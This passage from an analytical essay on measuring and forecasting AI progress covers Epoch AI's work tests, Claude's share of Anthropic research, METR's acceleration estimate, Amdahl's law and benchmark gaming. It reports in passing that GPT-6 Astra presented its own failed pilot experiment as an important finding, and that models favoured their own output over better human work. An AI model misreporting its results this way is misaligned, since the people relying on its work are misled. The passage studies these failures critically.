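That is 0.8 hours less than doing the task without AI, so the expert can do only about 13% more work. If the model's success rate fell below 27%, reviewing its attempts would take more time than they saved. At 83%, with the same review time, the expert would need 2.9 hours and could do more than twice as much work as without AI. A rising success rate therefore has a small economic effect at first and a much larger one later, which may help explain why test scores have risen faster than measured productivity.

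The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every bad result and that the task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, as in GDPval. Finding out what a client wants can be a large part of a professional's job, and neither test includes much of it.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing models on its own work, which it knows how to judge. In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Epoch then assembled a larger set of tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October 2026 round had 11, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded each result against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that the result met every requirement and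 Epoch could hand the task to AI.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Otherwise the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

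In one of the October results, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues say anyone submitting work of this standard would have had it rejected or sent back.

An average of 82% can coexist with no finished tasks because a task is finished only when every requirement is met. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

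| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, and the last few are often the hardest. Still, the table shows why the share of completed work can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index may have come from a fairly steady improvement in quality.

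Epoch's headline result partly reflects how it maintains the test. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once models have mastered them, its results will always show that models have mastered none. The chart task is evidence that AI had reached the employee standard on at least one small piece of Epoch's work by October.

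The 17-point gap between the two leading models is harder to explain. Their predecessors tied at 65% in October. Both successors gained several points on the capability index, but only Anthropic's did better on Epoch's tasks, assuming that staff graded both rounds the same way. With about a dozen tasks, a few unusually good results could account for some of the gap. The rest would be evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can differ greatly in how useful they are at work, a difference that a single capability scale cannot represent.

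### The share of AI research done by AI

AI research is a small part of the economy, but forecasters watch it closely because automating it could speed up everything else. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This figure is a share of all the company's research work, unlike OpenAI's success rates, which cover only delegated tasks.

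The share is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two concern how well people can oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. "Led" is a stronger claim than "helped" because, on an ordinary reading, a researcher who plans an experiment and has Claude write the code is still leading the work. It is weaker than "did alone", since people can supervise and correct work that Claude leads.

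The percentage depends on how much each piece of work counts. Suppose a team makes nine one-hour repairs and solves one 31-hour design problem. If Claude leads all the repairs and none of the design work, it has led 90% of the jobs but only 23% of the hours. Its share might be smaller still if the work were weighted by importance to the next model. The figure could also change if the company worked on different things, even if Claude stayed the same.

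Claude helps produce the ratings, so the measure is partly a self-assessment. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution, although judging who led a project is a different task from judging its quality. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because a high share advertises its product and supports the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor these measurements, which would help.

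Some forecasters have extrapolated the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, as expecting Claude to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The published figures for February and August fit a wide range of dates. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve, the kind Epoch and METR use, passes 90% in February 2027.

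### Why 26% of the work is not 26% more output

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 hours, and Claude does 26 hours' worth of that work almost instantly. The team still has 74 hours of work per project, so it can complete 135 projects in the time it used to spend on 100. If people need eight hours per project to check Claude's work, each project takes 82 hours and the gain falls from 35% to 22%.

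This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to machines with many processors. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and needs no time for it, output can rise by at most a factor of

**1 ÷ (1 − s)**

| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible output |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as much |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Raising the automated share of the work from 0 to 50% can at most double output, and so can raising it from 90% to 95%. The last few tasks that only people can do therefore limit the whole process. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint because people could not keep up. Having Claude write 80% of the code would raise output fivefold only if writing code were the whole job.

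The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Researchers may change the mix when one kind of work becomes easier, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Output can then rise more than the formula implies if the extra experiments substitute well for thought, but the extra work adds very little if the team mostly confirms the same few ideas.

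### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

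Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

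METR got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker than they are. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models, which outsiders cannot test, raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

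METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The share of work that Claude led cannot explain so large an effect by itself. Under Amdahl's law, a 26% share allows a speedup of at most 1.35 times, and the share was far lower for much of the year. Most of the benefit would have to come from work that people led with Claude's help, or from experiments that nobody would have run without it. Alternatively, METR's guess may be too high. METR itself thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

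Anthropic's own statements were slightly more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report to METR gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty is large enough that "nearly two" and "about two" hardly differ.

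Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic's redactions cover most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR had seen no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Amdahl's law is a reason to examine that claim in particular. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

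The remaining uncertainty has a large effect on predicted dates. A level of ability that was four years away at the old pace would be about two years away at 1.9 times that pace, a little under three at 1.4 times, and more than three and a half at 1.1 times. All of these estimates are too long if AI's contribution keeps growing.

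## Failures that recur across the yardsticks

A forecast based on a yardstick can have the wrong growth rate or the wrong endpoint. It can also rest on a weak assumption that a machine with a person's score can do what that person can do. When the yardstick is a single feat, there are no units, so an error in the growth rate means that the forecaster named the wrong date.

| Yardstick | What it predicted | What happened | Where the error lay | AI looked |
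|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test (1950) | A machine passes by about 2000 | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Growth rate and link | Nearer |
| Chess (1957) | A computer champion within ten years | Deep Blue won in 1997 and could only play chess | Growth rate and link | Nearer |
| Experts' list of feats (2022) | Most feats still years away | Nine came early, some before the survey | Growth rate | Further |
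| Brain-equivalent hardware (Moravec, 1998) | 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Roughly met from 2022, without human-level AI | Endpoint or link | Nearer |
| Brain-equivalent hardware (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2023 | About a hundred times too slow | Growth rate | Nearer |
| Training compute (2020) | Transformative AI by about 2050 | Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold | Growth rate; endpoint untested | Further |
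| Score on MATH (2021) | A little over 50% by 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | Growth rate | Further |
| Expert score on MMLU | 89.8% marks expert knowledge | GPT-4.1 passed it in 2025 without matching experts at work | Link | Nearer |
| Capability index (2026) | A leading score of 168 in November | 174 | Growth rate, slightly; no endpoint | Further |
| Time horizon (2025) | Month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031 | About 40 hours by September 2026, seven times the trend | Growth rate; link to real work | Further on rate, nearer on link |
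| Exposure of jobs (2013) | 47% of US workers at high risk, perhaps within two decades | AI proved useful to writers and almost useless to roofers | Link | Both |
| Freelance projects completed (2025) | No date | From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Endpoint: nobody measured a human score | Unclear |

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters used to overestimate how fast AI would progress, as Turing, Simon and Kurzweil all did. Since 2020, forecasts of training efficiency, test scores and task length have usually been too low, although the curve in *AI 2027* was too high.

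Errors in linking scores to human-level ability have mostly made AI look closer to human level than it was, because a machine tends to reach a score before it has the other abilities that a person with that score usually has. The main exception is tests built from tasks that AI fails. AI at first scored near zero on each version of ARC-AGI, which made it look further from human level than it was at most other things.

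Underestimating progress on a test can partly offset the error of treating test results as a measure of ordinary work. In 2025, METR's main trend implied a time horizon of about five and a half hours for September 2026. The actual figure on METR's tasks was about 40 hours, but OpenAI's data on the work its researchers delegate imply only a little over two. Someone who mistook the 2025 trend for a forecast about ordinary work would have been too high by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 18 if they had known the true pace on the tests.

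Many older forecasts were far too early. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

Lists like this exaggerate how over-optimistic forecasters have been. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast can be proven wrong only when its date passes, so every forecast proven wrong so far was too early. A forecast of 2100 may be decades too late, but nobody can show that yet. Mitchell's examples of optimism also include a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. AI now matches experts on some office work but fails most freelance projects, so Legg's date was too early by any strict definition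 of human level. The 2016 and 2022 surveys, which gave dates around 2060, may still prove to be further off than Legg's.

### What a study of 95 predictions found

People who predict dates from general impressions seem to favour dates about two decades away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950, and about a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A date that far off makes the work sound relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong for most of the forecaster's career.

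The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts predict no differently from other people, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the finding in 2026. In Armstrong's regrouped figures, given in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

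In the large surveys, researchers' predicted wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. It would have stayed the same if they always answered "about twenty years".

In a second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from five case studies that models do better than expert judgement. The later record supports them in one respect, which is that when a model fails, someone can find the faulty input and replace it, as Crox did with the training-compute forecast. But nobody has managed to explain why the 2023 expert survey gave dates 70 years apart for two nearly identical events.

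### Guessed endpoints

Forecasters base their endpoint for human-level AI on something else, such as the brain, and they can't test that choice against results until a human-level machine exists. Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, and the median estimates from Cotra's different anchors ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would not show how long the software will take to develop. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected computers running at 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He had predicted that cheap hardware would reach that speed in the 2020s, so the extra two or three decades were a separate guess.

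Armstrong and Sotala explain the problem by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". People can predict grind fairly well because it consists of steady work by many engineers, but they can't predict when someone will have a necessary new idea. Forecasting human-level AI from computer speed therefore works only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and many forecasters skip that step. Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The progress that followed faster chips counts against his view of computer speed, but it doesn't show that every necessary idea has been found.

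Mitchell objects to endpoints taken from the brain for a different reason, calling it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. Human thinking may depend on having a body, and if so, a count of the brain's operations leaves out what the body contributes. Language models have since matched experts on a good deal of office work without a body, so this objection is now strongest for physical jobs.

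When people also take a test, researchers can measure the human score instead of guessing it. GDPval does this best because it compares AI's work directly with an expert's. The capability index avoids a wrong endpoint only because it doesn't set one.

### Neglected inputs

A model with many inputs can depend almost entirely on one that its maker barely examined. Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress, the input that caused most of her error. Frey and Osborne's share of workers at high risk of automation ranges from 31% to 64%, depending on where an arbitrary cut-off is set.

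Growth rates are the most dangerous inputs to neglect because their errors compound. Algorithms improved about 2.3 times as much each year as forecasters had assumed, which compounds to a 64-fold error in effective compute over five years. A 64-fold error in the endpoint would stay the same size over that time.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered a less charitable explanation, that social pressure had more or less determined the result in advance. The reader suggested that a better figure for algorithms would have led to changes elsewhere in the model to keep the date respectable, but did not claim to know whether this had happened. Nobody can tell from the published model alone. Independent versions would make such pressure easier to detect, but Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

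Researchers estimate time horizons and the capability index from test results, so these measures depend less on hidden inputs, but they still depend on the choice of tests. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR changed its tasks.

### Passing a test by another route

A machine can match a person's score without having the abilities that usually go with that score in people. Deep Blue did this in chess by searching millions of positions, and GPT-4.5 did it in the Turing test by adopting a persona that used slang and short replies.

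Mitchell describes one way this happens, shortcut learning, in which a system finds statistical patterns in its training data that lead to the right answers for the wrong reasons, then fails when the patterns change. The names of benchmarks make this hard to see. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and similar tests, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for labels like "UNDERSTAND" that programmers gave to pieces of code and then believed.

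Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, about a third included a human baseline, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

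Even a sound exam can become a misleading benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, many of them on small benchmarks that no forecaster uses, so its percentages don't describe the yardsticks in the table. METR and the GDPval team, for instance, did measure people's performance.

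How a result was produced matters least when people want the result itself. A client who accepts a logo has no reason to care how the designer drew it, so measures that count finished work mostly avoid this failure.

### Scales that stop working near the top

A test can measure only systems that pass some of its tasks and fail others. As failures become rare, faulty questions and luck determine more of the result. MMLU scores bunched between 88% and 93%, and plausible time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

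The same weakness made MMLU's scores stop rising, which could be mistaken for a pause in progress, and made METR's estimate jump, which could be mistaken for an acceleration. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the model's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Testers can extend a scale by adding harder tasks, but the cost rises with the difficulty. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The capability index takes longer to reach its ceiling because it adds new benchmarks, although changing the mix of tests can distort its growth rate. Measures of computation have no ceiling.

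### Tasks that a computer can mark

Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, so testers prefer tasks with a definite answer. Most of METR's early tasks were of this kind, as are the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed automatic marking. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and only 13% used human ratings.

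Testing AI on tasks that are easy to mark can overstate its progress, because reinforcement learning favours the same tasks and models are likely to improve fastest on them. Suppose half of a job is easy to mark and half isn't. If AI's success rate rises from 40% to 90% on the first half and from 20% to 30% on the second, a benchmark drawn from the first half shows a gain of 50 percentage points, while the gain over the whole job is 30.

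The Remote Labor Index and GDPval use human judges instead, which makes them slower and more expensive, and the judges can disagree. Lee points out that employers also struggle to assess people on long, open-ended projects, so the difficulty would remain even with an unlimited budget.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised this point, now called Goodhart's law, to say that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. In AI, developers can raise a score by training on test questions or close copies of them, by reporting only their best results, or by tuning a model to please its judges. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), as they do so, the score increasingly measures the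 optimisation itself.

Forecasters have relied on the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. Models appear to have been trained on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

Selective reporting can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions of a model to a leaderboard whose scores have a random error of about 10 points, and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be about 15 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that developers may overfit to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed substantially from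 the model it released.

OpenAI reportedly funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had misused the problems, though none of this proves that it did.

Teachers have long known this problem as "teaching to the test". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that AI makes it worse, because a model can learn the style of a good answer separately from its substance. For example, a model may write that it could be wrong while remaining just as overconfident.

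Goodhart's law is a tendency, and some measures stay useful after they become targets. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) defends tests that score AI models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Researchers have tried to raise those scores for years, but simple tricks have not produced a perfect match, and the largest gains came from real advances in AI. Moore's law is a clearer case. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers planned around the trend to avoid falling behind. The target made the forecast more accurate, since chipmakers could meet it only by making denser chips.

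A measure is least open to gaming when the easiest way to raise it is to do what it is supposed to measure. Hardware prices meet this condition, while public benchmarks are the most vulnerable. Keeping test questions unpublished also helps. Similarly, OpenAI measured its models' loss on code that it had kept out of their training.

### Averages that hide uneven abilities

An average score lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but in many jobs they can't. GPT-5 scored 57% overall on a test of human-like abilities despite scoring zero on storing new memories. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, but didn't complete any of them to the standard of an employee.

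Uneven abilities also make partial progress hard to interpret. As Sarma and colleagues put it, a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Progress in those remaining fields might require an idea that nobody has had, or just more training data.

Statistical methods that look for a general ability behind many test scores can also mistake something else for that ability. If a school tested children aged 5 to 15, their results in running, reading and arithmetic would rise together, mostly because older children are better at all three, so the common factor would be age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard appeared to represent model size. Once Kearns accounted for size separately, the remaining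 abilities fitted the data better and predicted unfamiliar tests more accurately. The study did not examine Epoch's index, but it is a reason to doubt that one number for capability represents a single ability.

Lists of feats and Google DeepMind's proposed profile of ten faculties keep abilities separate, so their users have to decide which weaknesses matter. In an average, that decision is implicit in how the abilities are weighted.

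### Could any yardstick work?

Some sceptics think the search for a better measure is hopeless because there is no continuous path to measure. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a line that ends in AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. Mitchell lists the same error first among her four fallacies.

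This scepticism is wrong if it means that the quantities themselves can't be forecast. The price of computing followed Moravec's 1998 forecast for more than two decades. Language models' prediction error has fallen predictably with training compute over several orders of magnitude, and the length of tasks AI can finish has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Sarma and colleagues accordingly rate trends in compute as highly robust signals, but give specific dates for AGI a low rating.

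Dreyfus could accept all of these trends, because a monkey climbing a tree towards the moon also gains height smoothly. The question is whether progress will reach a limit short of human-level AI, and sceptics have had trouble saying where that limit is. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked an argument by Dreyfus that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In mid-2021, about eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. These mistakes weaken the case for a nearby limit, but they can't rule out a higher one. Long-term memory may be such a limit, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing new memories.

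*Why machines will still not rule the world* makes a more statistical argument. A fixed benchmark samples one kind of question, so a high score shows that a model does well on that kind. It can't show how the model will do when conditions change, as they constantly do outside a test. This is true of any single benchmark, but researchers can check what happens when the questions change. Abilities that Kearns estimated from some tests helped predict results on others, and METR's horizons kept growing exponentially after it replaced some of its tasks.

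Those checks moved models from one test to another. Moving from tests to ordinary work is a much larger change, and the only detailed figures for it come from inside AI companies. At OpenAI, the time horizon fell from about 40 hours on tests to a little over two hours on ordinary work.
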